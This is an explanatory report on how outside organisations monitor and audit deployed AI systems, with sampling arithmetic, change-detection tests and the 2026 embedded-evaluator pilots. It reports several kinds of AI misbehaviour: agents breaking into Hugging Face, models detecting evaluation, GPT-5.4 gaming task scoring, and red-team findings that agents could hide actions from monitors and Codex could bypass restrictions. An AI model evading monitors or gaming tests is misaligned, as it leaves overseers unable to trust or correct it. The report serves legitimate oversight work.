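# Third-party monitoring of deployed AI systems: who audits, with what access, and who pays

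## What third-party monitoring is and who does it

In third-party monitoring, an organisation that neither built nor runs an AI system checks how the system behaves, and whether its safeguards hold, while people are using it. Outside accountants have long examined company books, and independent laboratories have long tested electrical goods, but the practice is new in AI and few organisations do it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Demand for them jumped after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks without a person approving each step) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to bring outside evaluators into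 their companies, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### First, second and third parties

Suppose a furniture retailer puts a customer-service chatbot on its website. The retailer rents the language model, the software that reads a message and writes a reply, from the AI company that trained it, called the developer. The retailer then adds its own instructions (such as allowing refunds only within 30 days), a filter that blocks abusive messages, and a tool that lets the chatbot look up orders and issue refunds. The model and these additions make up the deployed system, and the retailer is its deployer. Often one company is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

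When a developer tests its own model, or a retailer using that model reads its own chat records, that is first-party checking. If the retailer hires someone to confirm that the developer is supplying what the contract promises, that is second-party checking. A third party is independent of both the developer and the retailer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses roughly this convention and adds that third-party auditors usually work to standards set beforehand.

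*Outsider Oversight* notes that some people would call an outside firm hired by the developer a third party, while others deny that it provides external oversight at all, because the company it examines is paying it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI auditing in the European Union, classes all contractors as second parties, including the "big four" accounting firms, and reserves "third party" for organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer.

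Taken literally, that rule excludes almost everyone to whom a developer gives inside access. It excludes Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays to test its safeguards from inside. It also excludes the nonprofit Transluce, which takes no money from OpenAI but has agreed terms with it on what Transluce staff may see and publish, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Those who still qualify mostly work without the company's permission. It is therefore more practical to count any body other than the developer and the deployer as a third party, and to investigate whether contracts and fees affect its judgement.

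### Evaluation, audit and monitoring

People use these three words loosely, often for the same activity. The chatbot helps to pull them apart.

An evaluation tests what a system can or will do under set conditions. For example, a tester writes 500 messages to a customer service bot, some honest and some trying to get a refund the customer isn't owed, and counts the bad replies. The result describes how the bot handled those 500 messages on that day.

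An audit checks a company's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard and reaches a conclusion. If the retailer claims that a member of staff approves every refund above $200, an auditor would pull the refund records, talk to the staff and report whether the rule held. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "verification" for confirming a specific claim and "assessment" for verification and evaluation together. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds two conditions for an external audit. The auditor must have formal access to the system and must reach a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. By this definition, an academic who tests the retailer's bot through the public website and publishes the results is not auditing it, however serious the faults she finds.

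Monitoring is repeated or continuous observation of a system in use. Every week somebody draws a sample of real conversations, counts how often the bot invented a returns policy, and looks into any sudden rise. A broader definition comes from Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. For them monitoring is any kind of measurement, "potentially continuous", once a system is in at least partial working operation. They sort it into six categories, which for the chatbot come out something like this:

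| Category | What a monitor of the chatbot would ask |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still give correct answers about orders and refunds? |
| Operational | Does it stay online and respond on a busy day? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand what they are talking to, and does it serve them well? |
| Security | Can an attacker trick it into paying out, or into revealing another customer's address? |
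| Compliance | Do its replies respect consumer and privacy law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Are people better or worse off for its wide use? |

Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators with privileged access to the big developers have mostly worked on a narrow range of problems: biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and deception by the model.

The three activities can also be combined. A monitor can rerun the same 500-message evaluation every Monday, and an auditor can examine whether a company's own monitoring works. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) did something close to such an audit in March 2026, when it tried to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. METR lists the exercise among the reviews on its *Featured Research* page.

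### Why a test before release is not enough

Much of the outside checking of AI models has so far taken place before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the usual arrangement, in which outside teams test early versions of a model with their own methods. OpenAI has done this since GPT-4, and the GPT-5 tests covered deception, offensive hacking and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. Such tests can catch faults before they harm customers. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American government institutes found problems that developers then fixed before launch.

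The system in use soon differs from the one that was tested. The developer trains the model further or changes how it runs to save computing power. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers swap in a weaker or compressed version when their servers are overloaded, without telling anyone. The retailer also rewrites the bot's instructions, loosens a filter that was annoying customers, and adds a tool for issuing discount codes. No single change seems big enough to justify a new round of testing. Brundage and colleagues think that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They mention one early tool, stampr-AI, which lets outsiders detect that something has changed by checking the model's "fingerprint" through its public interface.

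Users also send messages that testers didn't think of. Even a message that the testers did try can go wrong later, because a language model may answer the same input differently each time. If the bot makes a serious mistake in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 500 conversations has about a 5% chance of catching it ($1 - 0.9999^{500} \approx 0.049$). A bot that handles 20,000 conversations a day will make the mistake about twice a day, so someone who monitors it in use is far more likely to see the mistake, provided they can recognise it.

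Some misuse is invisible in any single conversation. Brundage and colleagues describe attackers who split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. Academics demonstrated this technique first, and investigators later found it in real use. Only someone who can compare records across accounts is likely to spot it.

Agents are harder to evaluate because most evaluations look for harm within a single use of a system, while an agent may work for a long time, use tools, act on the results of its own earlier steps and interact with other agents. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that results have more sources of variation when a test expands from a model to a system, and more again when it expands to several agents.

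Models also sometimes detect that they are being evaluated. Rao and colleagues cite cases of this, which raise the suspicion that models behave differently elsewhere. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. However, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks for the sake of some very long-term goal. Monitoring probably helps only in part, because it covers models in real use, but a model might still suspect that somebody reads the logs.

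The case for monitoring AI systems in use is strong, but third parties have done little of it in the strict sense. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found one-off assessments, with companies frequently updating their systems without giving outsiders new access. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues concluded that the best practices, validated methods and even the vocabulary were still at an early stage. The arrangements of late 2026 go somewhat further by using embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within the developer's offices or systems for a period. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI is due to start in early December 2026 and run for six weeks, which is longer than many pre-release tests but still temporary.

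### Public release and internal use

Brundage and colleagues consider a system deployed once a company makes it available for direct, economically relevant use by anyone, including its own staff, so a system can be deployed without being released to the public. An AI developer can use its newest model to write code and run experiments in-house before selling it, and may decide never to sell it. Outsiders who test only the public products will learn nothing about such a model.

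Some evaluators now think the main danger arises before a model is released. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). On this view, a check at launch comes too late, and some evaluators want to start during training.

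METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the clearest attempt so far at an outside check on how companies use AI internally. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, which are the notes a model writes while working toward an answer. The companies also shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI in-house. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when models are released.

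The retailer's customers will never use an internal model, but they still depend on the developer. Brundage and colleagues point out that an outside audit of the retailer would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. The retailer cannot arrange that by itself, which is one reason most of the debate about monitoring concerns a handful of developers and little of it concerns the many companies that build on their models.

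### Who the monitors are

Six kinds of organisation do this work or supply the means for it.

- Nonprofit evaluators live mainly on donations and grants. METR is the best known, and according to CNBC (2026) it has fewer than 50 full-time staff.
- For-profit evaluators sell tests and test results. Vals AI, which measures how well models perform industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026.
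- Monitoring vendors provide software for recording and analysing what a system does. One such product is Docent, a tool for studying the behaviour of agents, though its maker, Transluce, is a nonprofit and so not a typical vendor.
- Accounting and consulting firms bring large staffs and long experience of working inside other companies. Accenture is placing people from Faculty, its specialist AI business, at Anthropic.
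- Government institutes test models with public money. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States have both examined models before release.
- Academics, journalists and civil society groups work largely from public material. Reuel's research at Stanford belongs here, and so do the ratings in which the organisation SaferAI grades the safety frameworks that companies publish.

Third-party monitoring can be hard to distinguish from other work. A retailer that buys monitoring software and reads the results itself is doing first-party monitoring, which becomes third-party only when someone else sees the data. Embedded work can also be hard to classify. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports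 that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. Although Goodfire will publish its findings, its part of the programme sounds at least as much like technical consulting as oversight.

### Three questions and four answers

In the autumn of 2026, there was no settled answer to who should monitor deployed AI systems, what they should be allowed to see, or who should pay them. Anthropic conceded in September, in a post that CNBC quotes, that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed on 29 September, encourages using an independent auditor or evaluator but leaves those matters open.

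There are four competing views on how third-party monitoring should work. The first is that AI companies should choose their own assessors and agree the scope and terms with them directly. The second is that evaluators should take no fee from the companies they examine, and should set and publish the conditions under which they will work. The third is that the law should require developers to submit to private auditors licensed by government, which Fathom calls independent verification organisations. The fourth is that public inspectors with legal powers should do the monitoring, and that researchers who investigate without an invitation should be protected.

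In practice, people combine these views. METR takes no payment for its assessments, which fits the no-fee view, and OpenAI picked it as one of its assessors. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing while public authorities set the rules and punish negligent audits.

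## How a deployed model is monitored from outside

An outsider can monitor a furniture retailer's chatbot by requesting records of its real conversations or by testing it on the retailer's website. Testing needs nobody's agreement, but it shows only how the chatbot treats the tester. To see what happened to customers, the monitor needs the records, which somebody has to agree to hand over. With either method, the monitor must choose what to look at, screen it by machine, read some of it, alert someone who can fix the faults, and write up the result.

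### From raw logs to a report

The simplest record of a conversation is the usage account kept for billing. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models while they run, Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI all keep these accounts. They count the tokens (words or fragments of words) that go in and come out and, where relevant, the tokens the model uses for reasoning. From these counts, a monitor could tell that the replies of a retailer's chatbot had doubled in length overnight, but not that they had started to describe a returns policy that doesn't exist. To detect that, the monitor needs the text of the conversation, the instructions the retailer had given the chatbot that day, the refunds the chatbot issued, and the version of the model that answered.

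Records of what a deployed model does are hard to collect in one place. Rao and colleagues report that logs are often scattered across many machines, and that when several agents are running, communication delays make it impossible to capture what all of them are doing at one moment. When staff use AI through personal accounts, their employer's logs don't record it. Conversations also contain private matters, which is why designs such as *RouteScan* (2026) would show outside auditors only aggregated readings from the processors that run the model.

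The monitor then draws a sample. A random sample gives a fair picture of the whole, while a targeted one, such as every conversation that ended in a refund above $200, is better for finding a particular fault. The monitor has to record which kind it drew, because a targeted sample doesn't show how common the fault is overall.

A classifier usually does the screening. This is a program, sometimes itself a language model, that sorts conversations into categories such as "harmless" and "needs a look". *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), a case study of whether ChatGPT would help with surveillance work, recommends that people also read a subset of the responses, since classifiers may miss harmful ones. It also warns of replies that contain both refusal language and useful instructions. A monitor that only counts refusals would score such a reply as safe.

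Human review can substantially change the results of automatic scoring. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. Automatic scoring gave an estimate of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or scoring, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. This was a test under set conditions, but automatic scoring of live conversations could go wrong in the same way. OpenAI recommends that evaluators review samples every time they run an assessment.

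Reviewers who find something serious need to know whom to tell. Participants in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues wanted agreed baselines, along with thresholds for how far a system may drift before somebody must act. One found it unclear what the plan was "for when an anomaly is detected". Others asked who could act on a finding. With the chatbot, the retailer can switch off the refund tool within minutes, but only the developer can retrain the model, and an outside monitor can do neither. If nobody has agreed beforehand who will respond to a finding, the chatbot may keep paying refunds after the monitor has reported the problem.

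OpenAI wants evaluators to report the claim they tested, the exact system with its tools and safeguards, the effort they spent, and how they checked that the result was valid. OpenAI has an interest in this, since its own models are among those evaluated, but the list is sensible and most of it applies to monitoring. A monitor should also report the period covered, how it picked the conversations it examined, the error rates of its classifier, and the total number of conversations, because finding 12 harmful ones could be alarming if it searched a thousand but reassuring if it searched a billion.

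### How much a monitor has to read

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a popular model holds 10 million conversations a day, and 1 in 100,000 is seriously harmful. That makes 100 harmful conversations a day. A monitor draws 10,000 conversations at random and reads every one. The chance that the sample contains even one of the harmful ones is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

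or about 9.5%. On nine days out of ten the monitor will find nothing.

Finding no harmful conversations also proves little. If a random sample of $n$ conversations contains none, the monitor can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about $3/n$. For a sample of 10,000, that limit is 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 3,000 harmful conversations a day here, thirty times the real number. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the monitor would have to read about 300,000 conversations.

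Suppose a classifier screens all 10 million conversations, catching 90% of the 100 harmful ones and raising a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be real. Screening still helps, because harmful conversations would be almost 900 times as common among the flagged conversations as in the full traffic.

Reading the flagged conversations at three minutes each would take about 500 hours a day. That would require more than 60 people working eight-hour days, seven days a week, which is more than METR's full-time staff. A monitor could run a second, slower screen on the conversations before anyone reads them. If that screen kept 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms, about four people could read the rest.

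| What people read | Conversations per day | Harmful ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 10,000 | 0.1 on average |
| Everything the classifier flags | about 10,090 | 90 |
| What the second screen keeps | about 580 | 81 |

The saving depends on the second screen recognising the harmless conversations that the first wrongly flagged. If the two screens are similar models, they may well make the same mistakes.

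The classifier also misses 10 harmful conversations a day among the almost 10 million it doesn't flag. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would have about a 1% chance of including one, so the monitor can hardly confirm from live traffic that the classifier catches 90%. It has to test the classifier on conversations already known to be harmful, and good collections of correctly labelled examples are scarce. Rao and colleagues list this scarcity as a barrier, and cite research which found that reliable labels for live data are often late, expensive or never available.

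A monitor looking for rare, serious harm needs a classifier running over the whole stream of conversations, because a few thousand records chosen by the company are not enough. The monitor doesn't necessarily need a copy of the whole stream, since it could run its own classifier on the company's servers and copy only the flagged cases. If it receives only what the company's classifier flagged, it can count the false alarms but can't see the harmful conversations that classifier missed. The monitor also needs a team of trained readers, who are in short supply.

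Common faults are far easier to measure than rare ones. If a retailer's chatbot misstates the returns policy in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 10,000 conversations will contain about 100 examples, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. A small outside organisation could do this every month with modest access.

### Other obstacles to monitoring

The obstacles vary across the six kinds of monitoring that Rao and colleagues describe. To show that a system's performance has declined, a monitor needs to know how well it worked at the start, which nobody may have measured. Keeping a service online is a more familiar engineering problem, though scattered logs make it harder. The retailer can use a pop-up survey to ask customers how they feel about the chatbot, but most will ignore it and the unhappy ones will answer. Security monitoring is again difficult because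 a model may detect that it is being watched. On compliance, participants said that many organisations don't check whether users are breaking the terms of service.

Large-scale impacts may be the hardest to see in a log, because a harm spread thinly over thousands of people might not look like an incident in any one conversation. Models that anyone can download and run at home are also hard to monitor, as there may be no central operator with records to share.

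Some obstacles affect every kind of monitoring. There are no generally accepted standards for what to measure, and general-purpose tools are hard to build because a measure that suits a refund bot is of little use for a medical one. Vendors release new features faster than anyone can work out how to monitor them. A company may be unable to share activity logs because they contain personal data or because it has promised its business customers privacy. It is also unsettled how often a monitor should check a system, and one participant asked whether "continuous" monitoring really has to be continuous.

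Rao and colleagues collected opinions from workshops and papers and sorted them by theme, so their list shows what practitioners complain about but not how often each problem stops anyone. Workshop participants talked relatively more about human factors, while the papers dealt more with security. The report suggests this could mean researchers have neglected human factors.

### Monitoring vendors and their customers

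A growing number of tools, both commercial and free open-source, are meant to do some of this work for a company. One participant at the workshops held by Rao and colleagues asked whether anyone had assessed the third-party tools available.

The natural customer for such a tool is a company like the retailer. It already has the instructions it wrote, its customers' messages, the bot's replies and the list of refunds, and it can give a vendor copies of them all. The vendor can't see anything on the developer's side, including the inside of the model, the developer's own filters and the conversations of the developer's other clients. So the vendor might be able to tell the retailer that wrong refunds tripled on Tuesday, but not whether the developer had changed the model on Monday night.

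The retailer is paying to monitor another company's product, so it has no reason to protect the developer's reputation. It wants the vendor to find faults because it loses money when the bot pays out wrongly, and it can use a bad result to demand a fix, ask for a discount or move to a competitor. A developer that pays an outsider to monitor its own model may also sincerely want to find faults, but it is paying for credibility with customers and governments too, and a damning report would damage that credibility.

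The retailer's vendor doesn't necessarily protect the public, because the retailer cares most about faults that cost it money. The retailer will want to know if the bot is rude to customers, but it has less reason to pay someone to look for dangerous advice that never leads to a complaint, and it may even prefer not to have the evidence on file. It also has no obvious reason to publish what the vendor finds.

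Even the retailer may not be willing to pay. Rao and colleagues quote a participant who said that monitoring features need "customer buy-in", because otherwise customers have no incentive to pay extra for them. Others complained that AI makers and deployers have too little reason to worry about harm to other people. Monitoring is especially expensive when agent tasks are long or when it needs a human reader. The market will probably supply plenty of monitoring for faults that annoy paying customers, and much less for the rare harms in the example above.

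### Testing a service for silent changes

A monitor without access to logs can still ask a model the same questions repeatedly and watch for changes in the answers. Developers don't always notice when something goes wrong. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded the responses of its Claude models in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

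A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a different answer does not by itself show that the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) addresses this with a two-sample test from statistics. The tester sends a set of prompts many times to both a reference copy of the model and the service under test. If the service runs the same model, its answers should resemble the reference answers about as closely as the reference answers resemble each other.

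Their measure of resemblance is simple. It lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. Writing $\bar{k}$ for the average count, the distance between the reference $P$ and the service $Q$ is

$$D = \bar{k}(P,P) + \bar{k}(Q,Q) - 2\,\bar{k}(P,Q)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, and so do two of the service's answers. If a reference answer and a service answer match at only 15 on average, then $D = 20 + 20 - 30 = 10$. To find out whether 10 is a large distance, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. If the original distance is larger than almost all the distances from the random splits, the two sources probably differ.

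Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, by compressing them or adding a hidden watermark to their text. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It detected the mildest form of compression much less often. In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model), through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published models. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

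Some gaps were large. The version of one small Llama model that Perplexity served differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo, another company's model, did. Different answers are not necessarily worse, however, and on a coding test the distance was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that none of the companies saw the results before publication. The researchers also released their code, so others can repeat the work.

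*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running the test of Gao and colleagues every hour would cost $146 a year for one endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with 14 cents for its own method. The cheaper method sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and records the log probabilities, which are the scores the model gives to the most likely next tokens. These scores vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages and uses a shuffling test like the one above. In trials on 290 slightly altered copies of five small models, it distinguished changed models from unchanged ones more reliably than the older test did. However, few services reveal the scores. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the endpoints that answered did so.

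Chauvin and his colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Nobody outside the companies could confirm for certain that these were real, so the researchers counted a shift only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. Thirty-four of the changes affected models with public weights, where a user might expect the most stability. None were found at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

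The 2026 paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and their colleagues describes a method that doesn't need the scores. It uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. With the randomness setting at its lowest, a model normally gives the same first token every time, even after a slight change to the model. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can switch which one appears. The tester finds these prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. For most of the services tried, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints and put its cost at one-thirtieth of that of earlier methods that see only the text. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every model, so the tester doesn't have to search for special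 prompts each time a model changes.

All these tests can detect a change in a model's behavior, but they can't tell whether it came from a new safety filter, a cheaper copy of the model or a server fault. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a conceptual paper, argues that outputs alone generally can't settle what caused a change, though a reference copy of the model or its log probabilities would help. Anyone can download Llama to use as a reference, but with a closed model such as GPT or Claude, outsiders can only compare today's service with last month's. Sending more test prompts also won't show the monitor any of the harmful conversations that real users have.

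### When the audited model changes or disappears

A change in the model matters most to someone relying on an old audit. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in a start-up, keeping the business pitch the same while varying the founder's name and university. The September 2025 test used models from four providers. A year later, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way under the same name. Its provider had promised a fixed version, and the prompts were identical, but the overall pattern of bias had changed ($p = 0.005$). No single bias changed enough to pass the strictest statistical test, and the 2025 responses included no record of which model had produced them. But when Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, GPT-4.1's results showed no detectable change, which makes it less likely that the difference over the year was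 noise.

The other three models couldn't be audited again because their providers had retired them or withdrawn them from the service used for the first audit. Their successors also favoured founders from elite universities, but with a different pattern of bias. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software as evidence for up to a year. The providers in Facchini's study gave between zero and six months' notice of changes. An employer could therefore hold a valid audit of a model it no longer uses, and the employer would have to answer for the system even though the provider controls the model.

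Facchini recommends that providers attach a version record to every response and that a change in the model trigger a new audit, even if none is scheduled. Until providers supply these records, the cheap outside tests can trigger audits instead. A retailer's monitor could test the model every hour for a few cents a year, then request the logs and bring in human readers when a test detects a change. It would still need to check the logs regularly between those alerts, because customers can start using an unchanged model in new ways.

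## The case for assessors chosen by the AI company

Anyone who wants to read a developer's usage logs or examine an unreleased model needs the developer's consent, unless the law requires disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic have both started by choosing outside evaluators themselves and agreeing on terms with them. Neither company treats this arrangement as permanent. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that industry and governments should write a safety standard together, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed by video. The case for company-chosen assessors is mostly that they allow outside assessment to start before such a standard exists.

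### Why let the company choose

When critics attacked its programme in November, OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it would share what it learns to help the industry develop good practice. Anthropic had also admitted in September that there were no standards. A legislature that wrote the rules today would have to guess how many weeks an assessor needs, which records matter and how to keep them safe. Several pilots on different terms could provide some of that information.

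The company also knows things about its models that outsiders don't. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example from gpt-oss, its release of models that anyone can download and retrain. To learn how dangerous malicious users could make the models, OpenAI retrained them for harmful biology and hacking tasks and measured the results. Few outside organisations have the equipment or expertise to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI sent outside assessors its methods and results and collected their recommendations over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response, recorded which suggestions it had adopted, and explained why it had rejected the others. This is OpenAI's own account, but an assessor working from public information could hardly have given this kind of help.

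Of course, a company that knows where the risks lie also knows where it would rather nobody looked.

The most practical argument is that the company needs to protect its secrets. AI companies worry that evaluators they let in could carry proprietary information to rivals, as Reuters reported in October and CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* repeats. The worry is reasonable, because the same few evaluators work for competing developers and may learn training methods at one company that they still remember at the next. Some tests also need models with the usual refusals removed, which will answer even very harmful requests. A company has good reason to vet the people who handle such a model and to control the computers they use.

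A company that chooses its own assessors can start an assessment at once. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI gave them access to code, documentation and some technical staff. According to CNA, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

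That exercise is the best evidence for this view. Two people spent three weeks on it, it required no new law, and OpenAI says it fixed what they found. But the public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

### The September promises

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this and give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

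Taken at face value, a promise of employee-level access is a large one. An employee checking whether a model had learned to cheat could read the training code, rerun part of the training, search old records and ask the colleague who designed it. In a passage quoted by the magazine Mother Jones, METR similarly wrote in October that independent experimenters should ideally have the same kind of access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

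*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research on 29 September 2026, explains why assessors might need so much access. Apollo argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests on the finished model could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on things an assessor can't learn from the model alone, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place it runs and how staff react to a warning.

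OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports the two definitions they depend on. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that can be tested against evidence, and it should state the conditions it covers. For a retailer's chatbot, one claim might be that the model won't reveal one customer's address to another while a particular filter is running. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. It must also state its assumptions and any remaining risk.

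OpenAI wants assessors to work in four areas:

- They would check the safety cases for training, evaluation, internal use and public release. This includes asking whether staff followed the conditions in a safety case and whether the training rewarded deception.
- They would attack the safeguards with "grey-box" access, which shows some signals beyond the model's answers. They would try jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and test agents under realistic operating conditions.
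- They would measure dangerous capabilities in chemistry, biology, hacking and the improvement of AI by AI.
- They would investigate serious incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

According to Punto Informatico, the principles include clearly defined and agreed requests, transparent methods, and competent, independent assessors. Access should be proportionate and respect legal, security and intellectual-property limits. Constantin says developers would get time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, and could request redactions.

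These are sensible rules for a commissioned assessment, but they are narrower than what Altman had promised ten days earlier. An employee who suspects a problem can check other files, whereas an assessor with proportionate access to an agreed question may have to negotiate for more. OpenAI wrote that the access should let assessors identify risks the company had missed, but whether it can depends on how broadly the two sides define each question.

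A week later, President Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, interprets the review clause as a commitment to "independent assessments of our safety controls". That wording does not require employee-level access, and a company can satisfy it with assessors it picks itself. OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced its programme in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, which he takes as a sign that the company was retreating to the weaker of its two commitments.

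Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly for the Faculty staff who are to test its safeguards. Consultants are used to keeping clients' secrets, but Accenture also has a commercial interest in being hired again. Anthropic says it is still an open question how such work should be funded.

### What OpenAI agreed in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different job.

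| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, records of flagged behaviour | It can interview only employees whom OpenAI has authorised |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably also its monitoring systems | Saved versions of the model, records of its training and tests, monitoring records | The first phase covers a single training run |
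| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts, safety-case documents | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

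METR's assessment covers reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. A badly designed reward can teach the model to cheat. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the selected run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring systems.

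Apollo has the longest stay of those with a published schedule. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz reproduces from OpenAI's announcement:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their safeguards.
2. Strong tests do not provoke them into doing so.
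3. They have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If they reasoned about it, somebody could detect the reasoning.

The claims need different evidence. Checking the first requires the training data and the rewards, and checking the third requires records of what models did while OpenAI's staff were using them. Evidence for one claim may be of little use in assessing the others, since a model that was never rewarded for subversion might still attempt it.

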